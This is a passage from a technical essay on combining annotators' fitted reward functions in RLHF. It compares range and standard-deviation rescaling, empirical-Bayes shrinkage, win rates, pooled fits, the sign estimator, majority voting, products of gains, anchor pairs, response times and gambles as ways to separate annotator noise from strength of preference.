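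The two methods also differ in how they handle duplicates. In the example with ten answers, both annotators score three of the answers with tables the same as a fourth, and likewise for three of the answers without tables. Removing those six duplicates leaves both ranges at 1. But the sighted annotator's standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.41, and the winner when dividing by standard deviation switches to the mildly liked answer, by 2.49 to 2.43. Dividing by range keeps the same winner because of the condition on redundant options.

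The usual remedy is a large reference set that is the same for every person and every decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose weighting options by how likely a decision-maker is to face them. For a language model, the analyst could sample the model's ordinary answers and use each annotator's fitted reward function to predict rewards for all of them. Using the same answers for everyone also solves another problem: annotators usually see different answers, so some have a wide range only because they happened to see a terrible one.

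In a large set of answers, a single answer like D affects the standard deviation less than the range. If D is one answer in a hundred and the other 99 are split equally among answers like A, B and C, D still reduces the weight of annotators 2 and 3 by 60% when the analyst divides by range. When the analyst divides by standard deviation, D reduces their weight by only 10%, and C wins.

Rescaling separately for each decision is worse, because the group's choices can then form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the options C > B > A, A > C > B, and B > A > C. When only two options are available, rescaling amounts to a majority vote, so the group chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method has this defect.

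### Random answers and shrinkage

β_i cancelled because we assumed an exact fit. With limited data, part of every annotator's spread comes from chance, and rescaling amplifies that part too.

An annotator who clicks at random has no preference, but their fitted rewards still differ by chance. With ten answers per pair, their fitted difference for a pair fitted on its own has a standard deviation of about √(4/10) = 0.63. With three options, their range averages about 0.62. In the raw sum, they have about a third of the influence of annotator 2 and a tenth of the influence of annotator 1. After dividing by range, they have as much influence as either of them.

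More data doesn't help. With a thousand answers per pair, the random clicker's fitted differences shrink to about 0.06, so they barely affect the raw sum, but dividing by the range stretches them back to a full vote. An annotator gets no vote only if their fitted rewards are all exactly equal, which random clicking almost never produces.

Statisticians have a standard repair for estimates that contain a lot of chance, which is to pull them towards the population average. Let z_i(a) be annotator i's reward in standard deviations and m(a) the population mean for option a. The shrunken reward is

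m(a) + k_i × (z_i(a) − m(a)), where k_i = t² / (t² + q_i)

Here t² is the variance of people's true rescaled rewards around the population mean, and q_i is the share of annotator i's own variance that chance would produce. When q_i is close to 0, k_i is close to 1 and the annotator's rewards barely change. When q_i is large, their rewards move closer to the average person's. The method is called empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates m(a) and t² from the data instead of assuming them.

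An annotator who clicks at random has a q_i of about 1 no matter how many answers they give, because all of their variance comes from chance. If t² is 0.5, the factors are roughly as follows.

| | k_i with 10 answers per pair | k_i with 100 answers per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random clicker | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Annotator 1 also reaches 0.96 with a hundred answers per pair, despite being much more consistent than annotator 2. This shows what shrinkage does to the weights. If the analyst uses the factors k_i as weights when computing the population mean, adding up the shrunken rewards ranks the options in the same order as

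k_1 × z_1(a) + … + k_n × z_n(a)

Consistency therefore affects an annotator's weight again, but k_i cannot exceed 1, so nobody gets more than one full vote. An annotator with a clear preference and enough answers to show it gets close to that limit, and becoming even more consistent adds almost nothing to their weight.

The analyst has to rescale before shrinking, because dividing by each person's remaining spread after shrinking would amplify the leftover noise again. Even then, the random clicker in this example keeps about a third of a vote, so an analyst may prefer to remove people whose answers look entirely random.

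Shrinkage also disadvantages people with unusual needs and short records. If most annotators like tables, a blind annotator who has answered only a few questions gets a reward function that favors tables more than they do. Part of the equal say that rescaling was meant to give them then goes to the majority.

Raj (2026) tested a version of this repair on real annotators in *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage). The method fits a straight line for each annotator that converts an existing reward model's scores into that person's ratings. These lines can differ because one annotator may give most answers 80 out of 100 and another 40, and one may use the whole scale while another stays near the middle. The method shrinks each line's offset and slope towards the population mean and doesn't require retraining the reward model.

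This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's held-out ratings by 8.58% on the chatbot ratings in PRISM and by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, compared with a calibrator that uses one slope for everybody.

These gains are modest, but they suggest that annotators differ consistently in how they use rating scales and that shrinkage can estimate the differences from limited data. They don't show that rescaling leads to better group decisions, since Raj measured how well the method predicts individual ratings. The method also requires numerical ratings. Pairwise choices contain no information about an annotator's offset, so only the slope would carry over.

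## View four: do not sum separately fitted rewards

Rescaling adjusts the spread of each person's rewards but still adds them up. A more radical response is not to add separately fitted rewards at all. Each annotator's rewards are measured in units of that annotator's own noise, so on this view adding them across annotators doesn't measure anything, and the group should decide by another rule. The main candidates are based on how often each option wins, which option most people prefer, or the product of everyone's gains. Several of these rules still give consistent annotators extra weight, though much less than the raw sum does.

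### Average win rates

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use win rates in a system that adapts to each user. One neural network condenses a few of a user's choices into a vector. A second network takes this vector and an outcome, and predicts the outcome's reward for that user. The predicted rewards had "vastly different scales" for different users. This made it harder to train one policy for all of them, and it hid the outcomes on which users disagree, because rewards in different units can't be compared directly.

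Their solution is to replace an outcome's reward with the probability that the user would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative:

win rate of a for annotator i = average over alternatives b of σ(r_i(a) − r_i(b))

Their example of the problem is slightly off. They write that if a user prefers one state to another, rewards of 100 and 50 fit the choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. That is true, but the gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows a shift of the zero point, not a change of scale.

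A real change of scale would alter the predicted choices, unless the user never makes an error. That exception may explain much of what Poddar and colleagues saw. The simulated users in their maze task always preferred the position closer to their goal, so larger rewards always fit a little better, as they do for an annotator with fifty unanimous answers, and the scale depends on when training stops.

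The experiments used simulated robots. In one task, a robot in a maze had to reach the user's favourite of several goals. In another, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, depending on the user. A reward model that ignored differences between users sent the maze robot to the wrong goal. With the personalized version, the maze robot did nearly as well as one that knew the user's goal, and using win rates instead of raw rewards improved its performance further.

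Dividing each user's rewards by the largest reward for any user also gave decent results, and did as well as win rates in the box task. Dividing by the user's average reward failed badly, probably because the average depends on the arbitrary zero point. The average can therefore be close to zero or even negative, and dividing by a negative average reverses the user's preferences.

These experiments show that win rates make training easier. They don't test whether win rates treat people fairly, because the system is designed to give each user what that user wants and never sums rewards across users.

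Poddar and colleagues call the probabilities "appropriately scaled" because they always lie between 0 and 1. But a noisy annotator's probabilities are all closer to 50%, so their win rates differ less between options and have less influence on the sum. With two options, an annotator who picks A at rate p moves the total in proportion to p − 1/2. The table compares this influence with the annotator's influence on the raw sum, counting an annotator who picks A 75% of the time as 1.

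| How often the annotator picks their favourite | Influence in the raw sum | Influence in the sum of win rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 1.96 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 2.00 |

Below 75%, the two rules are almost the same because the logistic function is nearly a straight line there, so consistency still matters about as much among annotators who waver a lot. The rules differ for highly consistent annotators, since with win rates nobody can count for more than two annotators at 75%. Someone who clicks at random has a win rate of about 50% for everything and therefore almost no influence, whereas dividing by the range would give them a full vote.

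In the example with three annotators and three options, each option has two opponents. The table adds up its win rates against both.

| Option | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3, each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.98 | 0.32 | 2.62 |
| B | 0.87 | 1.16 | 3.19 |
| C | 0.14 | 1.53 | 3.20 |

C wins narrowly. Annotator 1's win rates cover a range of 1.84 and the others' a range of 1.21, so annotator 1 has about one and a half times the influence of each of them, compared with three times in the raw sum. This extra influence can still change the winner, since B would win if annotator 1's inverse temperature were 6.2 instead of 6. If it were 2, like the others', C would beat B comfortably, by 3.53 to 3.16. A never wins, however consistent annotator 1 becomes.

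Win rates also depend on which alternatives are included. If the analyst removes A, B beats C by 1.57 to 1.43, although A was last and nobody's fitted rewards have changed. C had been ahead only because annotators 2 and 3 choose it over A even more reliably than they choose B over A.

The overall noise level can also change which response has the highest win rate, even when it is the same for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with two equally large groups and three responses. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. The first response has the highest win rate, but the second does if everyone becomes twice as noisy. The second response wins under the raw sum at both noise levels, because doubling everyone's noise halves all the rewards and keeps the order the same.

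### One fit for everybody's choices

The usual pooled fit in RLHF ranks responses by how often they won, provided that every response has its own reward and all responses meet the same mix of opponents. Under these conditions, the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number, and a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. The main example therefore has the same narrow winner, C, under a pooled fit as under win rates.

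One practical difference is that pooling counts answers instead of people, so an annotator who answers ten times as many questions has ten times as much influence.

Developers normally make the reward a function of a response's features, which complicates the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, who wrote *The Sign Estimator*, derive the implicit weights for this case. Let d be the difference between two responses' features, and let v_i be annotator i's vector of coefficients, so that they choose the first response with probability σ(d · v_i). The length of v_i grows with annotator i's inverse temperature. A pooled fit looks for a single vector v that satisfies

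average of d × σ(d · v) = average over annotators of (average of d × σ(d · v_i))

If the feature differences follow a standard normal distribution, an identity that statisticians call Stein's lemma simplifies both sides:

average of d × σ(d · v_i) = v_i × average of p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that annotator i picks the first response of a pair. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a choice between two options. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.01 for a choice that someone makes 99% of the time. The pooled vector therefore points in the same direction as the sum of everyone's vectors, after multiplying each by the average variance of that person's choices.

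This variance offsets much of the extra length of a consistent annotator's vector. It falls to zero as annotators become more consistent, but the vector it multiplies gets longer, and influence depends on their product. The 2025 preprint's claim that the influence of very confident users falls to zero therefore doesn't follow from the formula. The figures below are for annotators whose utility coefficients have length 1.

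| Inverse temperature | Average variance of choices | Influence on the pooled fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 |

The influence never falls, and it levels off at about 0.40, the height of the normal curve at its centre. An annotator with an inverse temperature of 6 has about 1.3 times as much influence as one with an inverse temperature of 2, compared with three times as much in the raw sum.

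There is also a simpler argument that doesn't assume normally distributed features. Someone who always chooses the same response adds a whole win to that response's record every time, and the pooled fit has to account for those wins. In the lay summary of the 2026 conference version, which is worded more carefully than the preprint, strong preferences get "too little influence" and weak or uncertain ones get too much.

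Whether this influence is too little depends on why some people's preferences look strong. Shirali and colleagues describe three groups of equal size who compare summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

A pooled fit ranks the medium summary first because it wins slightly more than half its comparisons. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", since the medium summary has the lowest average reward and only group 3 likes it best, by a small margin.

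Summing the separately fitted rewards assumes that everyone has the same amount of noise, so a reward of 4 means that groups 1 and 2 care more. Suppose instead that all three groups care equally and group 3 is four times as noisy. Dividing the first two groups' rewards by 4 then gives totals of 1 for the short summary, 1.5 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. The medium summary is now the best choice, which matches the pooled fit.

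They recommend the opposite of view four. They want to maximize the average reward, and they conclude that training individualized reward models, despite the cost, is the way to do this without wasting data. That would be good advice if every annotator had the same inverse temperature. If inverse temperatures differ, averaging those models again gives more weight to the more consistent annotators.

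### Matching the majority of choices

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias also want the average reward, but without fitting anyone separately. Their method, the sign estimator, keeps the pooled data and changes what counts as a good fit. An ordinary fit tries to match the probability of each choice, which no single vector can do when people disagree. The sign estimator only tries to predict which response people chose. It looks for the vector v of length 1 that maximizes

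average of y × sign(d · v)

where y is +1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. A correct prediction adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, however confident the prediction was.

The method assumes that for every person whose vector differs from the average in one direction, someone else's differs equally in the opposite direction. Suppose the first response's average reward is higher than the second's by t, and two such people have reward differences of t + e and t − e. Their chances of choosing the first response add up to more than 1 exactly when t is positive. So in any pair, the response that people choose more often also has the higher average reward. A vector that agrees with these majorities as often as possible will then point in the same direction as the average vector.

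With enough data, the estimator finds this direction, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most statistical estimates. The exact maximization is also too hard to compute in general, so the method replaces the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

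They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people that draw on each person's answers to about 500 questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each twin and asked how likely the twin was to prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from a public dataset of assistant answers. They fitted a vector to each twin from these probabilities and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth.

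The pooled fit missed the direction of the average vector by 63°, and the sign estimator missed it by 41°. The pooled fit ranked the two responses differently from the average vector on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so on about 8%. When the researchers increased the variance between twins twelvefold, these rates rose to 18% and 11%.

These are sizeable improvements, but the target is itself an average of separately fitted vectors, which is what the raw sum computes. A twin with more extreme probabilities has a longer vector, so it counts for more in the target. The researchers therefore treat reward spread as utility, which makes the pooled fit's discounting of confident users an error. Someone who attributes the spread to noise would want much of that discounting. The experiment can't show which view is right, because a twin's spread depends on how confident GPT-4o-mini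 is about that person, not on how much the person cares or how carefully they read.

The symmetry assumption also fails when a few people have unusually long vectors on one side of a dispute. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one answer by a fitted difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by 4. The average reward favours the alternative by 0.5, but the first answer wins 52% of all choices, so both the pooled fit and the sign estimator select it.

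In the main example, the sign estimator puts B first, because B wins 54% of its comparisons with A and 52% of those with C. Neither the raw sum nor the pooled fit does. B's majority over C depends on annotator 1's consistency. If annotator 1's inverse temperature were below about 4.4, C would win most of its comparisons with B.

### One person, one vote

Consistency has no effect if the analyst first finds which option each annotator chooses more often and then counts annotators. In the main example, C then beats both A and B by two votes to one.

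Giving each annotator one vote requires enough answers from each person to tell which option they favour. An annotator who picks A 51% of the time will often seem to favour B, even after a hundred answers, and someone who clicks at random still gets a full vote. If each annotator answers only once, counting annotators is the same as counting choices, and the choices of noisy annotators partly cancel out again.

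Majority choice also discards all information about strength of preference. If one annotator can't read an answer and two others find it slightly better, that answer wins. The results can also form a cycle, as they can when rescaling on each decision separately.

But a language model doesn't always need a single winner. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose training a small set of reward functions, each with its own weight and its own policy. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer the first should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Only the order in which each function ranks responses matters, so the spread of its rewards has no effect.

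In the main example, one reward function with weight 1/3 could rank A, B, C, and another with weight 2/3 could rank C, B, A. The system could show users both A and C, let each user choose a policy, or answer with A one third of the time. Annotator 1 would have exactly a one-third share.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions this takes depends on how closely the shares must match, not on the number of annotators. An average squared error of ε requires at most a constant multiple of 1/ε reward functions. The number matters because each reward function needs its own fine-tuned model.

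But they define each annotator by a fixed order of preference and don't mention noise. If the shares come from single answers, people will choose A over C 41% of the time in the main example, not 33%. If annotator 1 were as noisy as the others, the figure would be 37%. Consistency therefore affects the shares a little, though the spread of the rewards does not.

### Multiplying gains

For each option, the analyst can multiply together every annotator's gain over their own worst option. This keeps some information about strength of preference without comparing people's units.

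| Option | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3, each | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.53 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

B wins because it is the only option that no annotator ranks last, and it would win whatever the three inverse temperatures were. Many people will find this result attractive, since B is a compromise that gives the first annotator 30% of their range and the other two 70% of theirs.

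The product's weakness is that it depends on a zero point, which the annotators' choices don't determine. Suppose the analyst instead sets each person's zero point below their worst option by their full range, the gap between their worst and best options. In units of that range, the gains from A, B and C are 2, 1.3 and 1 for annotator 1, and 1, 1.7 and 2 for each of the others. The products are 2 for A, 3.76 for B and 4 for C, so C wins. As the zero point moves further down, the product ranks the options more and more like a sum of range-rescaled rewards.

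Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining people's rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits their choices. This rules out multiplying the rewards or picking the option that is best for the worst-off person. The result doesn't determine the weights, but they remark that unequal weights need a strong justification, and a raw sum of rewards from people with different amounts of noise weights those people unequally without any such justification.

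Using the worst option as zero also makes the result depend on which options are in the set. If the analyst adds the offensive answer D, which has a reward of −3 for annotators 2 and 3, every other option becomes a large gain for them. The product is then 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 for A, about 35 for B and 0 for C, so A, annotator 1's favourite, wins.

Another problem is that the product gives every annotator a veto, because any annotator's worst option gets a zero, which makes its product zero. In a large group, almost every option will be somebody's worst, so almost every product will be zero. If an annotator clicks at random, their worst option is determined by chance, but it still gets a zero.

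Engineers who combine scores this way usually add a floor, which keeps one bad score from setting the total to zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender system that rescales several objectives to between 0 and 1, raises anything below 0.0001 to 0.0001, and takes a weighted geometric mean, which is a product with adjustable exponents.

This is reasonable for a few objectives the designers chose themselves. If annotators replaced the objectives and all had equal exponents, each annotator who likes an option least would divide its product by 10,000 compared with an annotator who likes it best. In a large group, the winner would usually be the option that the fewest annotators ranked last, and an annotator who clicked at random would count as much as one who read every answer.

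## Can noise be told from strength of preference?

Knowing how noisy the three annotators are would make the main example easy to settle. Given their fitted rewards, A benefits the group most if annotator 1's inverse temperature is less than 1.5 times that of the other two, and C does if it is more. Pairwise choices can't reveal this ratio, because collecting more of them only makes the estimate of the product β_i × u_i more precise and doesn't separate the two factors.

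Asking the same question twice can separate noise from preferences that the reward function leaves out. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, point out that people's choices look random to a researcher when they depend on factors missing from the model. Suppose the reward function contains only brevity, and an annotator always picks the funnier answer. Their coefficient on brevity will be close to zero, like that of someone who clicks at random, but they will give the same answers again next week and the random clicker won't. The repeated questions can show that the annotator isn't noisy, but not how much they care about humor.

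### One answer per person, or many

With most datasets, an analyst can't even measure the product of inverse temperature and preference strength for each person. Gölz and colleagues study the extreme case, in which each user answers only once. Suppose everyone has an inverse temperature of 6, about 23% of people prefer A to B by 1, and the rest prefer B to A by 0.1. A and B then each win half of all comparisons, although the average utility is 0.23 for A and 0.08 for B. If A and B swapped places, the answers would look the same, so no method could identify the better option from them.

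Gölz and colleagues hide one option like A among many like B, so that a lucky guess is unlikely too. They prove that the best achievable average utility can then exceed what any method obtains by a factor of

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 3 when β is 6. The cause is the flat end of the logistic curve, where a large difference in utility adds few extra wins. They also note that the problem would disappear if each user compared every pair many times.

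Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions are enough. In their setting, each user compares one pair d times, and the analyst wants to rank the options by average utility when the closest two differ by Δ. The obvious method estimates each user's utility difference, limits each estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages the results. It can need a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ², because limiting the estimates biases them. If a user's true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias.

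Their better methods need only a multiple of log(1/Δ), so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repetitions instead of quadrupling them. They use the fact that the log-odds equal an infinite sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

With d answers, an analyst can estimate the first d terms without bias, since p³, for example, is the chance that an option wins three times in a row. For an annotator who picks A 90% of the time, the true value is 2.20, and the missing terms total 0.18 after ten answers and 0.04 after twenty. A randomized version stops early for most users. In one set of simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 answers per user on average, although a few users had to answer more times.

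Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. With d answers per user, the data depend only on the population averages of p, p², …, pᵈ. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages but differ in which option has the higher average utility.

This solves a real problem cleanly, but it assumes the point in dispute, because the estimators divide everyone's log-odds by a single inverse temperature that the analyst already knows. Dividing by one number leaves the ranking of the raw sum unchanged, even if people's inverse temperatures differ. In the main example, more repetitions would therefore increase confidence in A, even if annotator 1 is merely the more careful reader.

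### Temperature normalization

An analyst can separate an annotator's consistency from their strength of preference only if the strength is known for at least one comparison. For this, temperature normalization uses anchor pairs, which are pairs of answers where everyone should prefer one to the other by about the same amount, g. An anchor pair might be an answer and a copy of it with the last paragraph missing.

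Each annotator compares the anchor pair many times, scattered among other comparisons so that they don't simply remember what they said. The log-odds of picking the better answer are β_i × g, so the analyst can estimate

β_i = ln(anchor rate / (1 − anchor rate)) / g

where the anchor rate is the share of trials in which annotator i picks the better answer. Dividing all of annotator i's fitted rewards by this estimate gives their utilities, and the analyst adds those up.

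In the main example, let g be 0.5. If annotator 1 has an anchor rate of 95% and the other two have 73%, the estimates are about 6, 2 and 2, which supports the story in which annotator 1 reads more carefully. If all three have a rate of 73%, each estimate is about 2, which supports the story in which annotator 1 cares three times as much. The last row of the table shows how the method can go wrong.

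| What is true | Anchor rates | Estimated β_i | Totals for A, B, C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 is less noisy | 95%, 73%, 73% | 6, 2, 2 | 1, 1.7, 2 | C |
| Annotator 1 cares more, but not about the anchor pair | 73%, 73%, 73% | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2.3, 2 | A |
| Annotator 1 cares more, including about the anchor pair | 95%, 73%, 73% | 6, 2, 2 | 1, 1.7, 2 | C (wrongly) |

The analyst doesn't have to get g right. If the true gap were 1 instead of 0.5, every β_i would be half as large and every utility twice as large, but the ranking would be the same. The gap does have to be equal for everyone. When the other two annotators have an anchor rate of 73%, the verdict changes when annotator 1's rate is 82%, so a gap 50% larger for annotator 1 is enough to turn the second row's result into the third's.

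The method also needs many answers from each annotator. With a hundred anchor trials each, the inverse temperature estimate of 2 has a standard error of about 0.45, and the estimate of 6 has a standard error of about 0.9. With forty trials, an annotator whose true rate of picking the better answer is 95% has a 13% chance of never picking the worse one. Their estimated inverse temperature is then infinite, and dividing by it reduces all their rewards to zero. A regularizer would prevent that, but weight would again depend on the number of answers, this time in the opposite direction, because an annotator with more unanimous anchor trials would get less weight.

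### Are the gaps equal?

An analyst can test part of the equal-gap assumption with several anchor pairs. Suppose everyone has a gap of 0.5 on one pair and 0.25 on another. Their log-odds on the first pair should then be twice their log-odds on the second, however noisy they are. Someone with an inverse temperature of 2 should have rates of 73% and 62%, and someone with 6 should have 95% and 82%. If annotator 1 has 95% and 62%, either the gaps aren't equal for everyone or annotator 1 is noisier on the second pair.

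But an annotator with an inverse temperature of 2 who cares three times as much about both pairs would pass, with rates of 95% and 82%. The test can detect people who care unusually much about one anchor pair compared with another, but not people who care more about everything, because tripling all of someone's utilities has the same effect on their choice rates for every pair as tripling their inverse temperature.

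Choosing anchor pairs far from the subject that divides people makes it easier to defend the assumption of equal gaps, but harder to defend the assumption that each annotator is equally noisy on both subjects. Few people have a personal stake in whether a recipe lists the flour twice, so equal gaps are plausible there. But an annotator's noise on recipes may differ a lot from their noise on medical advice, which is the noise the analyst needs to measure. Anchor pairs about medicine would have the right noise, but an annotator who has the illness in question may well have a larger gap than the others.

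Using many anchor pairs on many subjects would average out people's particular interests. But if the analyst uses every prompt as an anchor, temperature normalization amounts to dividing each person's rewards by their average spread, which is the broad rescaling of view three. The only difference is that temperature normalization requires a reason to believe the chosen gaps are equal.

Economists have long used money as a common scale for preferences. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose define a person's willingness to pay for a feature as their coefficient on that feature divided by their coefficient on cost. Noise shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio. Adding up willingness to pay therefore removes differences in consistency, but it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. As a result,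 a poor patient who badly needs the clearer answer may count for less than a rich one who slightly prefers the other answer.

### Response times

People usually answer easy comparisons faster than hard ones, so an annotator's response time is evidence of how far apart the options seemed. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, working paper 2018, journal article 2021) shows how much an analyst can learn from response times under different assumptions about noise.

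If the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, choosing one option most of the time doesn't prove a preference for it. Someone might pick A 60% of the time and still prefer B, if their errors usually favour A by a little and occasionally favour B by a lot. Their choices of B would then be fast, because the perceived difference would be large. If their choices of B are slow enough compared with their choices of A, this explanation fails and they must prefer A.

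If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose an annotator's utility for C exceeds their utility for A by D, and they pick C 80% of the time. The perceived difference is below 0 in the other 20% of trials, so by symmetry it is above 2D in another 20%. Those trials are the fastest quarter of their choices of C, so the 25th percentile of response times for those choices corresponds to a perceived difference of 2D. The analyst can find the corresponding time for C against B, using the percentile implied by that pair's choice rate. If that time is shorter, the annotator prefers C to B by more than they prefer C to A, so they prefer A to B, even if they never compared the two. Choice rates alone could give the wrong ranking, because the annotator might be noisier on one pair than on the other.

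These results require only that larger perceived differences lead to faster answers, but they apply to one person at a time. To compare two people, the analyst would also have to know that perceived difference and response time are related in the same way for both.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, makes stronger assumptions and delivers more. In this model, evidence for one option over the other builds up at a speed equal to the utility difference D, with random fluctuations on top. The person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary at a height h on either side. A cautious person has a high boundary. The chance p of picking the better option is σ(2h × D), so the inverse temperature is 2h. The average response time is

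h × (2p − 1) / D

because the evidence has moved h × (2p − 1) on average by the time of the answer, at speed D. Choices depend on h multiplied by D and times depend roughly on h divided by D, so an analyst who has both can solve for each.

| Comparing A with C | Inverse temperature | Utility difference | Picks their favourite | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1, if less noisy | 6 | 1 | 99.8% | 2.99 |
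| Annotator 1, if they care more | 2 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

The two explanations for annotator 1 predict identical choices, but the careful reader takes nine times as long as the person who cares more. (The time unit is arbitrary.) Response time separates these explanations more sharply than any other evidence considered here.

Response times also help where choices contain the least information. If annotator 1 cared four times as much instead of three, with the same caution, they would pick A 99.97% of the time instead of 99.75%, a difference an analyst could hardly notice, but their average response time would fall by a quarter. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds, in theory and in experiments, that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response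 Time* (2025) proves that when the reward is linear in the features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and it proposes a fitting method that also uses times. *ResponseRank* cites evidence that response times often correlate with the reward differences that models learn from choices alone.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply the drift-diffusion model to anonymous annotators who answer once each. Choices alone can't identify average utility in this case. The researchers turn each response time into an estimate of that annotator's utility difference. Each estimate is very rough but unbiased, so the average of the estimates converges to the population's average utility difference. This avoids the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved.

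However, the method requires everyone to have the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues describe as "tantamount to assuming a common temperature". In an appendix, they find that if boundaries differ, their estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so the method treats everyone as if they were as hasty as the hastiest annotator. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group of annotators. With enough answers per person, an analyst could presumably estimate one for each annotator, provided that each person's level of caution stays the same throughout.

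Their test on real data can't show whether this would remove noise. It used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate of average preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. But the target was the average of the participants' separately fitted Bradley–Terry coefficients, which differs from the raw sum only in scale, so any participants who were less noisy than others had extra weight in the target too.

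Response times can separate caution from strength of preference, but they can't separate skill from strength of preference. To fix a unit, the model sets the size of the random fluctuations in the evidence to 1 for everyone. Suppose a nurse cares no more than other annotators about a medical answer but sees the difference more clearly, so that the fluctuations are a third as large, and answers after gathering a third as much evidence. The nurse's choices and times would match those of someone who cares three times as much.

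The other problem is that response times include reading time. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for a fixed delay before the decision starts, but leave delays that differ between people for future work. Language model annotators spend much of their time reading, and some read slowly or in a second language. If the analyst mistakes this reading time for caution, the estimated inverse temperature for these annotators will be too high and their estimated utilities too small. Standard alignment datasets don't yet record response times, although Echenique and colleagues argue that they easily could.

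### Gambles

Relative utilitarianism starts from choices between gambles, which can measure utility independently of how noisy a person's choices are. An analyst looks for the gamble between A and C that a person picks over B half the time. Noise moves other choice rates towards 50% but doesn't move this point, provided the errors are symmetric.

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used this method in 1951. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets and treated a person as indifferent to a bet if they accepted it about half the time. They calculated utilities for amounts of money from those bets alone and used the remaining bets as a check. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with the higher utility more often when the difference in utility was larger.

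This is good evidence that noise and utility are separate within a person, and that choices become more reliable as the difference in utility grows. An analyst could use the same method to test whether fitted rewards have the shape that relative utilitarianism requires. But it doesn't help to choose between the two stories about annotator 1. Gambles measure utility as a share of each person's own range, and B lies 30% of the way from C to A in both stories, so annotator 1 would make the same choices between gambles in either.

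### Asking people how much they care

An analyst could ask annotators how much better one answer is, or have them rate each answer. Ratings add information, but not always enough to tell noise from strength of preference. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), evaluators compare pairs of items and also say yes or no to whether a single item seems to lie above some threshold. If all the utilities and the threshold double, and the evaluators' accuracy on both kinds of question halves, every probability stays the same. The yes-or-no ratings therefore fix the zero point of the utilities but not their unit.

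Asking people to judge each response against two thresholds a known distance apart would separate noise from strength of preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each response has an unknown average reward and normally distributed noise of unknown size. Suppose the thresholds are "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If people call a response acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 50% of the time, its average reward is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. If they instead call it acceptable 98% of the time, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

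The paper estimates noise for each response, not for each annotator. Applying the idea to annotators would require the gap between "acceptable" and "excellent" to be the same for every annotator. This is the equal-gap assumption applied to rating words instead of anchor pairs, and it is a strong one, given how differently people use rating scales.

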